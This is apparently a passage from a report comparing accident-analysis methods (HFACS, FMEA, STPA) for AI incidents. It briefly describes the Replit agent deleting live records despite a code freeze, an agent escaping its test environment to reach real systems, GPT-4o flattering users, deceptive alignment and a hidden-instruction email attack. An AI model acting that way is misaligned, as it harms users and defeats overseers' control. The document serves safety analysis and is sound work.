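OpenAI both trained GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so its case is simpler than most. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a more complicated, fictional case. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't call for help. Investigators interview the people involved and read the robot's "ethical black box", a recorder that Winfield and colleagues want every robot to carry. It would store recent sensor inputs, movements and high-level decisions, much like a flight data recorder.

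The investigators then draw a graph of causes and apply a counterfactual test to each link, asking whether the second event would still have happened without the first. Using this method, called why-because analysis, they identify two separate accidents. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard, and the robot did not contribute to the fall. The robot failed to raise the alarm because it had lost its connection to the home's central hub and because disinfectant had probably damaged its sensors. The cleaner had wiped the robot every week because the retirement complex required it. When the robot lost its connection, it notified Rose, who probably did not understand the problem, and it had no way to alert an engineer.

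In HFACS terms, the cleaner committed no violation. The cleaning rule is an operational process at the retirement complex. The robot's dependence on the hub is a design decision by its manufacturer, and the hub may come from another supplier. But drawing the graph does not guarantee that the remedies reach the right people. Five of the six recommendations change the equipment, and the sixth is to advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot, although the complex made the cleaning rule.

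An investigation inside one company would probably find only that company's share of the causes. Winfield and colleagues note that local investigations usually stay within a single organisation, while national bodies such as the NTSB can examine regulators and the dealings between firms. No such body existed for care robots in 2020. The researchers proposed a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and human-robot interaction, a senior manager from the accident site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. An investigation of an AI agent incident would need a similar team, with someone from each firm that supplied the model, the product or the tools.

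Coders could then fill in the supervision and organisation levels once for each company. This would keep a developer's missing test separate from a deployer's careless permissions. Coders would still have no obvious place to record failures between companies, for example when a developer knows about a weakness and its customers don't.

### Adding a level for outside influences

Researchers in other industries have already found HFACS's four levels too few. *Application of a human error framework to conduct train accident/incident investigations* (Reinach and Viale, 2006) adapted HFACS for six railway accidents and incidents, as part of a study of remotely controlled locomotives, which US rail yards had recently introduced. It added a fifth level, "outside factors", above the organisation. *Human factors analysis and classification system for the oil and gas industry* (Theophilus, Esenowo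 and colleagues, 2017) lists this and similar changes made elsewhere, and adds its own.

| Industry | Categories at the fifth level |
| --- | --- |
| Railways | Regulatory oversight; economic, political, social and legal environment |
| Mining | Regulatory factors; other factors |
| Shipping | Gaps in legislation; failures of administration; design flaws |
| Construction | Political, regulatory, market and social influences |
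| Aviation (one variant) | Maintenance, airport staff, regulation, air traffic control, other people |
| Oil and gas | International industry standards; national regulatory framework |

The categories differ so much that "outside" has no agreed meaning. *Correlation in Causality* recounts that, in mining, later researchers replaced the first two categories with management, policy, economic and historical factors.

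With its extra level, the shipping version can include flaws in the law among the causes of an accident. For *Exploring the Underlying Causes of Chinese Eastern Star, Korean Sewol, and Thai Phoenix Ferry Accidents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), four safety experts coded three ferry disasters. The *Sewol* capsized in 2014 with more than twice its permitted cargo, killing 304 people, most of them schoolchildren. The four ordinary levels cover the overloading, the badly trained crew and the captain's order to stay in the cabins. The fifth covers the law that had raised the maximum age of passenger ships from 20 to 30 years, and a safety act that did not limit the kind of refit that had made the ship unstable.

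The fifth level also adds a boundary that coders can disagree about. The experts coded careless work by ship inspectors in the *Eastern Star* disaster as inadequate supervision, although the fifth level has a category for authorities that fail to enforce the rules.

An AI version would face the same difficulty more often, because what counts as outside depends on the company at the centre. When a hospital deploys a chatbot, the developer's decisions are an outside influence on the hospital, but in an investigation of the developer they are organisational. Coders could limit the fifth level to bodies that neither build nor deploy the system, such as regulators, standards bodies and competitors. OpenAI does not discuss regulation or competition in its accounts of the GPT-4o update, so coders would leave this level blank, even though either may have contributed.

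Two changes that Theophilus and colleagues made below the fifth level may be more useful for AI. They added "management of change" to the organisational influences, to cover companies that change equipment or procedures without proper planning and communication. This category describes the GPT-4o update better than any original HFACS category, because the fault arose from combining changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They also added "contractor environment" to the preconditions, because contractors work over 75% of the hours in oil and gas and may not share the host company's habits. A company that deploys another firm's model or tool is in a similar position.

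The evidence for the oil and gas version is thin. Theophilus and colleagues applied its 26 categories to 11 US refinery accidents and suggested that failures in regulatory standards would "automatically" create the preconditions for accidents. A statistical association among 11 accidents cannot support that claim.

They also added sabotage by a disgruntled insider, which they distinguish from attacks by outsiders. An email with hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak, is an attack by an outsider, so an AI version would need a separate category for outsider attacks.

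### Are some AI accidents unavoidable?

HFACS assumes that someone could have closed the holes, but normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding central control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling, and decentralising does the reverse, so an organisation cannot easily escape both problems.

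Williams and Yampolskiy turned this theory into a checklist for AI systems. An analyst lists everything the AI can affect and rates the coupling and complexity of each connection. Connections that are both tightly coupled and complex get the worst rating. If the risk is medium or higher, they recommend simplifying whatever surrounds the AI and adding central control. They also ask how much damage a malicious person could do through each connection.

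One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples shows the limits of such estimates. They put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about $200. Before they published, a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They acknowledge in a footnote that this exceeded the harm they had expected.

By their definitions, the GPT-4o update was probably complex and tightly coupled. Its training changes interacted in a way nobody had predicted, and the update reached all users in two days. Normal accident theory therefore explains the surprise fairly well, but it is a poor explanation of the release, because some testers had noticed a problem and the company could have tested for sycophancy. If investigators had called this a normal accident, they might have stopped investigating too early.

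High reliability theory, the main rival to normal accident theory, studies organisations that run dangerous systems for years with few major accidents. These organisations put safety first, train constantly and let people close to the work make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on earlier work that reconciles the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. Even a reliable organisation can drift as people find quicker ways to work and stop following written procedures. It is then unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination again.

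### Drift in AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to this kind of drift. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until NASA expected engineers to prove that a launch was dangerous instead of requiring managers to show that it was safe. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather, but managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

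Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in such disasters:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution.
- **False assurance from prior success** treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from the people who could act on it, through ordinary divisions of labour and reporting lines.
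- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

*Challenger* illustrates the first two. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates secrecy, because the plant's operators had handled small faults with informal workarounds that nobody systematically reported. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 illustrate the loss of oversight. Boeing had given a flight-control program more power while letting it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

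The link from these disasters to AI companies rests mostly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted just as it did at NASA, but they cite general work on AI races, including a 2016 theoretical model and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rather than records of release decisions. They have more direct evidence on secrecy and oversight. Several safety researchers who left leading companies said publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and the companies write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. The Hugging Face attack shows that serious failures occur, but a single incident cannot show that standards slipped over time.

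Barkett and colleagues admit most of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and revised policies could also come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish learning from drifting standards, they suggest comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy with events at the time. A company's rules should change after new safety information if it is learning, and loosen after moves by competitors if its standards are drifting. They leave this test to future work.

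HFACS has trouble classifying practices that an organisation has normalised. A routine violation needs a rule that people habitually break, and failure to correct a known problem needs a supervisor who recognises the problem. Once a practice is normalised, people follow the rules and see no problem, so a coder finds neither. The organisational climate and operational process categories could still apply, but a coder can rarely tell from a single incident that a standard used to be higher.

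The GPT-4o release resembles the *Challenger* decision in one respect, in that doubts had to outweigh favourable data before anyone would stop the release or the launch. But one release is not enough to show drift. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. To look for drift, an investigator would need the testers' comments on each update and a record of whether the company had overridden similar doubts before.

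### Six lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a broader argument. They argue that safety belongs to the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and that a good benchmark score is little evidence of it. The AUC in their title is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They list six lessons that the AI industry has not learned, and illustrate each with older disasters and signs of the same fault in computing.

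| Lesson | Older cases | Evidence from software or AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger*; the Therac-25 radiation machine | A US health-care algorithm used past spending to measure medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | General claims about targets that reward releases |
| Permanent rush erodes safety margins | Chernobyl; the submarine USS *Scorpion* | General claims about a culture of speed |
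| Employees hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, which changed its risk model after a stress test exposed a weakness | Frances Haugen's testimony that Meta ignored its own findings on Instagram and teenage girls |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | A faulty update to security software that disabled computers worldwide |
| Companies push responsibility onto operators | Air France 447 | The Tempe crash |

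The health-care algorithm and Haugen's testimony are evidence about particular products and companies. The rows on incentives and rush rest largely on analogy, and the security update did not involve a learned model. None of the cases in the table concerns the release of a language model, so the GPT-4o accounts add something missing from Kroll and colleagues' list. They fit the fifth lesson well because changes that looked beneficial separately had a bad effect together.

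Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that a company can install a safety culture the way it installs software. This matters for HFACS because a coder could easily record "weak safety culture" under organisational climate and stop there. In the Tempe crash investigation, the NTSB avoided this by tying the culture to specific gaps, such as the missing safety plan. Kroll and colleagues are also doubtful about official critics, who provide only the appearance of scrutiny if they lack access to information or influence over decisions. Their effectiveness depends on whether the company has agreed in advance that certain concerns will stop a launch.

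Their best example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running work with an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure that a service may have over a period. If failures exceed the budget, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override this rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The rule works partly because outages also hurt the business. That incentive is weaker when a model's bad behaviour pleases its users.

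OpenAI has made a commitment of this kind by promising to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The commitment is looser than an error budget because the company set no threshold and did not say who can overrule the testers.

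## What does failure mode and effects analysis add for AI systems?

OpenAI can block a launch over a behaviour problem only if someone has thought of the problem beforehand and tested for it. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, no release test tracked sycophancy. Engineers in other industries use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find such gaps. They list the ways each part of a product or step of a process could fail, then rank the failures to decide which to deal with first. The US armed forces formalised the method in 1949, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes its spread to spaceflight, carmaking and healthcare.

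Whereas an HFACS analyst works back from an accident to the people and organisations behind it, an FMEA team takes a design that has not failed yet, goes through it part by part, and traces each possible fault to its effects. The team can therefore include failures that have never happened. It can also treat a faulty model as a cause in its own right, where an HFACS coder would put it under technological environment. But an FMEA table has no levels like those in HFACS, so it does not prompt the team to look at supervisors or senior managers.

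### The steps and the score

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in seven steps, which can be illustrated with a bicycle tyre.

1. List what the part has to do. The tyre has to hold air.
2. List the ways it could fail to do so, called failure modes. The tyre could burst.
3. Work out the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. A burst at speed could throw the rider.
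4. Find the cause and rate how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10. The rubber wears thin.
5. List the controls that could reveal the failure in time, and rate detection from 1 to 10. The rider may notice the wear before setting off.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN).
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The formula is

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection,

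so the score runs from 1 to 1,000. The detection rating measures how hard a failure is to detect. As Wheeler (2011) explains, 10 stands for a failure that is severe, very likely or impossible to detect. The direction is easy to get wrong. Rismani and colleagues' own list gives 10 to the failures most likely to be detected, which would rank an obvious fault above a hidden one.

### A worked example from medical imaging

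Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply FMEA to a machine-learning system that helps physicians read scans. They take the method from a 2016 report on radiation therapy, a field where clinics have long run complicated and dangerous equipment. In their example, a scanner produces images, the system marks organs or possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The rating scales have these end points:

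| Rating | 1 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | No effect | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Failure unlikely, in under 0.01% of cases | Failures inevitable, in over 5% of cases |
| Detection | Under a 0.01% chance that the failure goes undetected | Over a 20% chance that it goes undetected |

Some of the scores follow. Mercolli and colleagues chose them for illustration, and warn clinics not to copy them.

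| Step | Cause of failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Model prediction | Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model prediction | Input outside the range the model was built for | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Model prediction | Model that is not robust | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Interpretation | Human error | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
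| Interpretation | Faulty output from the model | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |

A model is not robust if a slight change in the input can spoil its answer. Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline the liver in CT scans, and it did well on test images. When they altered an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, the outline became clearly worse. Good test results therefore do not rule out this failure. The team rates its occurrence at only 3 because nobody in a clinic is likely to alter scans on purpose. They rate its detection at 10, partly because the first round of an FMEA ignores any checks already in place.

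For the second round, Mercolli and colleagues draw a fault tree, working back from a wrong treatment. A faulty model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss it, so the team can lower the detection rating. They do not give the new figure, but a rating of 2, which they use for faulty output at the interpretation step, would cut the RPN from 240 to 48.

That is a large reduction to base on the physicians' attention. Uber also relied on a person to catch its software's mistakes, and in the Tempe crash that person was watching a show. A clinic could measure how often its physicians miss planted errors before it lowers the rating. Mercolli and colleagues recommend using several barriers instead of one and regularly running in-house tests that include altered, random and corrupted images. These tests would also reveal a change in the model after a software update.

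The method appeals to clinics because they can use it even when the vendor keeps the model's design secret. A clinic can assume the worst about the model and build checks around it.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection has a risk priority number (RPN) of 60, the product of the three ratings. So does a failure rated 3, 4 and 5. The first could kill a patient, and the second is a minor fault that happens more often and is harder to detect, but a team that ranks by RPN would give them the same priority. In total, 24 combinations of ratings produce 60, counting different orders separately. The scale from 1 to 1,000 also has only 120 possible values, with none between 900 and 1,000.

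The ratings are ranks, which put failures in order without showing how far apart they are. An article in Quality Digest therefore calls multiplying them invalid. On the medical scales, a failure rated 10 for occurrence is at least 500 times as frequent as one rated 1, and a failure rated 10 for detection is at least 2,000 times as likely to go undetected, yet either difference multiplies the RPN by only ten.

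This problem is worst for rare catastrophes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an FMEA entry for the process that trains a model on human ratings. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful, unprompted action. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero. With a severity of 10, an occurrence of 1 and a detection rating of 10, the RPN would be 100, which is less than half the imaging model's score and lower than the score for a physician's ordinary mistake.

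*The Role of Risk Modeling* comes to the opposite conclusion, that the risk is serious enough to justify significant investment. It uses a variant called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which usually ranks by severity and probability and leaves out detection. Multiplying the remaining ratings would still give only 10 out of 100, so dropping detection does not explain the difference. The conclusion follows only if severity is given much more weight than its rating provides.

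Engineers have proposed several fixes. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank failures without turning qualitative judgements into numbers. A 2019 handbook for the car industry offers "action priority", which gives most weight to severity and least to detection. A team can also act on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10. Any of these would separate the two failures that score 60, but the occurrence rating for something like deceptive alignment would still be a guess.

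### FMEA as part of an internal audit

In the medical example, a failure is a wrong result. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, extend the idea of failure to include ethical harm. They knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI products at production scale. They make it part of an audit that a company carries out on its own product before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. A failure in this audit includes any breach of the company's publicly adopted principles.

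The FMEA begins at the mapping stage, when auditors also interview the engineers and record who is responsible for what. The auditors use research, interviews and existing documentation to list known problems with the data and the model, then rank the risks so that testers know where to start.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with two invented products. One screens reports for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The other, a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, would fail people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors find that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a reason to test the detector on older people.

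Rating severity for the screening tool means comparing the harm of breaking up a family with the harm of a child being injured, which an engineer cannot do by measurement. Raji and colleagues therefore want outside experts and members of marginalised groups in the ethical review. Because both products are invented, the paper shows where FMEA would fit in an audit, but not whether it finds problems that ordinary testing misses.

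### What practitioners thought of it

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Most interviews lasted an hour. The interviewer asked about current practice, then spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods and ten minutes discussing it. The methods were FMEA, with a car tyre as the example, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control and feedback, with a new surgical technique as the example. The interviewer alternated which method came first.

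The participants strongly agreed that both methods would add structure that their work lacked. Many were somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, but parts of STPA were new to them. A few noticed similarities between FMEA and the exercises they already used to foresee harms. The participants were good at naming failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could name them all.

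They had more trouble with other steps:

- **Functions.** A tyre has a few clear functions, but a large model's abilities are spread across its weights and have no clear boundaries. Participants found it easier to list the intended uses of a product or the stages of its development.
- **Effects.** They wanted guidance on whose harm to count: the company's, the user's or society's.
- **Ratings.** One researcher said that you "don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

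They liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and what those people could lose, whereas one of them described FMEA as "very agnostic to the socio-technical context". But some thought that any diagram of control and feedback would oversimplify social life, and they expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. They also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined application.

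Several objections were more about how companies work than about the methods. Product teams get credit for launches. A product manager said that FMEA and STPA were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

These are first impressions from participants who were not experts in safety engineering and did not carry out a full analysis. Most worked for large multinationals. The interviews are good evidence of what would make adoption difficult, but only weak evidence about which method finds more failures. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier eight-participant study in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

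### Twelve failure modes for AI systems

A ready-made list of failure modes would help with the practitioners' worry about missing some. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, supply one, which they call AI-FMEA. They first divide failures into four levels:

1. **Technical component.** The model, its data or its software fails, for example by making a wrong prediction or inventing a fact.
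2. **Operational loop.** Individual outputs may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or doesn't stop.
3. **Agentic conduct.** The agent's actions go beyond what someone authorised, or breach requirements such as honesty and privacy.
4. **Network and governance.** Errors spread between agents, or people oversee the system badly.

The levels describe how far a failure extends through a system, whereas the levels of HFACS form a chain of command. One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity evaluations like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. The agent discovers a way out of its test environment (level 1), goes past the intended limits (level 2) and affects real systems without permission (level 3), while the people running the test oversee the environment poorly (level 4).

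For each of 12 failure modes they give typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. The table shows eight.

| Failure mode | Level | Typical cause | Signal | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | Errors on a fixed set of test cases | Monitoring and re-testing |
| Brittleness | 1–2 | Reliance on surface cues | Large change after a paraphrase | Checks on the format of inputs and outputs |
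| Unsound reasoning | 1–2 | Invented premises | Contradictions between repeated runs | Check the steps before any action |
| Tool failure | 1–2 | Timeouts, changed interfaces | A rise in tool errors | Automatic cut-offs |
| Bad memory | 2 | Stale or planted entries | Unsupported claims that recur | Filter what the agent stores |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Excess permissions, no rollback | An attempt to delete something | Least privilege, confirmation |
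| Containment failure in a test | 3–4 | Weakened safeguards, real targets | Traffic that leaves the test environment | Lists of permitted destinations |
| Information lost between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising | Missing facts after a handover | Pass on the source text |

The other four are overconfidence, unsupported claims, harmful group behaviour among agents, and traps set by an attacker in material that the agent reads.

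Pan and colleagues give no ratings, so the table is a checklist that a team would still have to score for its own system. They propose estimating risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, which uses real quantities instead of the ranks in an RPN. They add that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a small sample can easily miss the cases that contribute most to the average.

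### Coding incidents with FMEA categories

FMEA is meant to anticipate failures, but its categories can also describe past incidents. Pan and colleagues briefly apply them to two well-known cases. Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government a report containing nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues classify both as mainly level 1 failures. That describes the software reasonably well, but it leaves out the role of whoever at Deloitte should have checked the references, which an HFACS coder would look for under supervision.

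In some cases the FMEA categories are easier to apply than HFACS codes. The Replit deletion fits "unsafe action", with excess permissions as a cause and confirmation as a control. To code the unsafe act in HFACS, the coder had to decide on very little evidence whether the agent had made an error or committed a violation, but the FMEA failure mode is the same either way. The GPT-4o update has no obvious place among the 12 FMEA categories, since none of them covers a model that learns to flatter its users.

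The ratings transfer much less well than the categories. Each was a forecast, and an incident changes what it means.

Severity ratings should cover what a failure could do as well as what it did. EchoLeak harmed nobody because researchers found it first, so a coder who rated only the outcome would give it a 1. Detection ratings mean little for public incidents, because almost all of them got past whatever controls existed.

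Estimating occurrence requires knowing how often the system ran without failing. Pan and colleagues show why with California records of disengagements, the moments when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode, from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per 1,000 miles (0.593 versus 0.083). AI incident reports rarely include an equivalent of mileage, so Pan and colleagues would use them to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

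In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, tried to sort failures after they had occurred. They replaced detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure's effects spread, and planned to rate each finding by severity, probability and exposure. They could use only severity, because the other two need data from real deployment and their data came from a simulation.

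The simulation ran an AI system for auditing 220 times on sets of invented financial documents. Automatic checks produced 10,453 findings, and sorting by severity left 243 for people to investigate. Of those 243, 220 were false alarms. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, and one check reported them as missing in every run. Anything that check found was rated "critical". FMEA normally rates types of failure in advance, but an analyst coding incidents needs to rate the event itself.

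### Failures that a part-by-part analysis can miss

Some failures arise from how components interact, even when no single component is faulty. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no component appears to have failed in isolation. Boston and colleagues' audit system had a similar problem. The software identified each document's type but did not pass it on, so a later stage read every document as an invoice. Younus and colleagues list missed interactions like these among FMEA's persistent weaknesses.

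FMEA can catch more failures in simple chains if the team defines each part's function well. If the retrieval software's function is to find the current procedure, then finding an old one is a failure and gets a row in the table. The team can also add rows for the connections between parts, or analyse a whole process, as Mercolli and colleagues did. But ten parts have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so listing every combination soon becomes impractical. The GPT-4o update failed because of how its changes combined, and a separate row for each change would probably have shown no problem. Methods that start from control and feedback, such as STPA, suit this kind of failure better.

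Occurrence rates also shift with use. A drop in image quality or a new group of patients can make an unchanged medical model fail more often. An attack that nobody has tried can become common within days of being published. A failure in 0.005% of uses gets the lowest occurrence rating on the medical scale, but it would happen 50 times a day in a service with a million daily uses.

Developers can treat FMEA ratings as temporary. Pan and colleagues want them to record how much a system is used along with its failures, and to re-test whatever a new model, tool or prompt could affect. Their driving data show that failure rates can be tracked over time. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's slight improvement could have been chance. Keeping the ratings current takes regular work, though, and Younus and colleagues note that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance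 exercise and let the documents go out of date.

The hardest failures are those that nobody can detect in advance. FMEA works best where engineers have a history of failures to draw on, and new AI systems have little such history. A test can also miss a failure that the team has listed. Boston and colleagues planted errors in 100 sets of documents, but their checks could not tell these sets from clean ones, because faulty connections in the system produced the same alarms in both. The detection rating for one failure can therefore depend on whether the team has fixed another, and a table that lists each failure in its own row does not show this.

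Limited permissions, confirmation before deletion and a working rollback reduce the damage whatever made the agent act, so they help even against failures that nobody predicted. This matters a great deal for deceptive alignment, because if a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

After a failure, investigators can compare it with the FMEA that the developer made before release, if there is one. If the failure isn't in the table, the team didn't foresee it. If it is there with a low rating, the team misjudged it. If it had a high rating and nobody acted, an HFACS coder has good evidence for "failure to correct a known problem". The public record did not contain enough evidence to assign that code to either the Tempe crash or the GPT-4o update.

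## Do methods based on control and feedback explain AI incidents better than levels of causes?

FMEA examines a design part by part, and HFACS sorts the causes of an accident into levels. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that both miss many accidents in systems that depend on software. She proposes the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. STAMP is clearly better for AI incidents in which several causes combine, as they did in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it is poorly suited to counting causes across hundreds of incidents.

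### Controllers, feedback and unsafe actions

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its control actions using a control algorithm (its rules or habits for deciding) and a process model (its picture of what the process is doing). An air traffic controller, for example, instructs pilots according to where she thinks their aircraft are. If her picture is out of date, she can follow every procedure and still send two aircraft towards each other.

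Control loops also form a hierarchy. Managers control crews through schedules and training, and a regulator controls the airline through rules and inspections. An analyst can therefore include government, which the original HFACS leaves out, without adding a level for it.

Two methods use this model. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for possible accidents while they can still change the design. Investigators use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) to explain an accident that has already happened.

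STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths or leaked data, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, and with which feedback.
3. List the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why a controller might take each unsafe action, and why a safe action might not be carried out properly.

An FMEA team would ask how an aircraft's brakes could fail. An STPA analyst also asks when a command to brake would be dangerous even if the brakes worked perfectly. The answer depends on the context, so each entry in the list has to state one. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four types of unsafe control action with an automatic braking system:

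| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not provide a needed action | The system does not brake after landing |
| The controller provides an action that is dangerous in the context | The system brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system brakes too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

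An investigator using CAST starts from the accident. The investigator then draws the control structure and looks for unenforced safety limits, control actions that were carried out incorrectly, and missing or inadequate feedback (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019, *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*). For the people involved, the investigator can also record the context, flaws in their understanding and coordination problems.

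Control diagrams remove one difficulty with coding AI incidents in HFACS. In the Tempe crash, most of the codes depended on whether the coder treated the test driver or Uber's software as the operator. In a control diagram both are controllers of the same car, so the analyst does not have to choose. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will still find the problem when considering what happens if that feedback is late or missing.

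The Replit deletion also becomes easier to describe, because the analyst does not have to decide whether the agent made an error or committed a violation. The analyst can record that Jason Lemkin's code freeze was a safe control action that the agent did not carry out, and that Replit had no mechanism to enforce it. Explaining why the agent went ahead is as hard as before, because its process model is hidden, just as its intentions are. The log would show the feedback the agent received, such as the empty query results, but not how the agent interpreted it.

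### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas group HFACS with fault trees because they think it assumes a chain of failures. They regard the domino and Swiss cheese models as essentially the same model. One premise of that model is that an accident requires a failure, meaning that a part breaks or a person makes a mistake.

Thomas (2018) gives a counterexample, the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. To determine this, it checked for a weight of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The aircraft landed on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reversers stayed locked for nine seconds, until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along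 a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

The Mars Polar Lander had a similar problem. According to Leveson and Thomas, sensors in its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. As a result, the software's process model wrongly showed that the lander had landed, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

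Accidents of this kind also happen with AI agents. In researchers' reconstruction of the Replit incident, the tests worked as intended but still erased the live records.

This objection applies less to HFACS than to FMEA, because HFACS categories do not require a broken part. A coder could put the A320's software under technological environment, and the lander's missing requirement under operational process. Leveson and Thomas themselves trace such accidents to flaws in the engineering process, which is an organisational cause. But the organisation in an HFACS analysis is normally the airline, and Airbus chose the threshold. Coding the software under technological environment also would not show that the threshold was too high.

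### Causes that combine

HFACS and FMEA both encourage analysts to study causes one at a time. According to Leveson and Thomas, this is legitimate only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two at a time. Safety often doesn't meet these conditions, unlike weight, which anyone can measure by weighing the pieces of an object and adding up the results.

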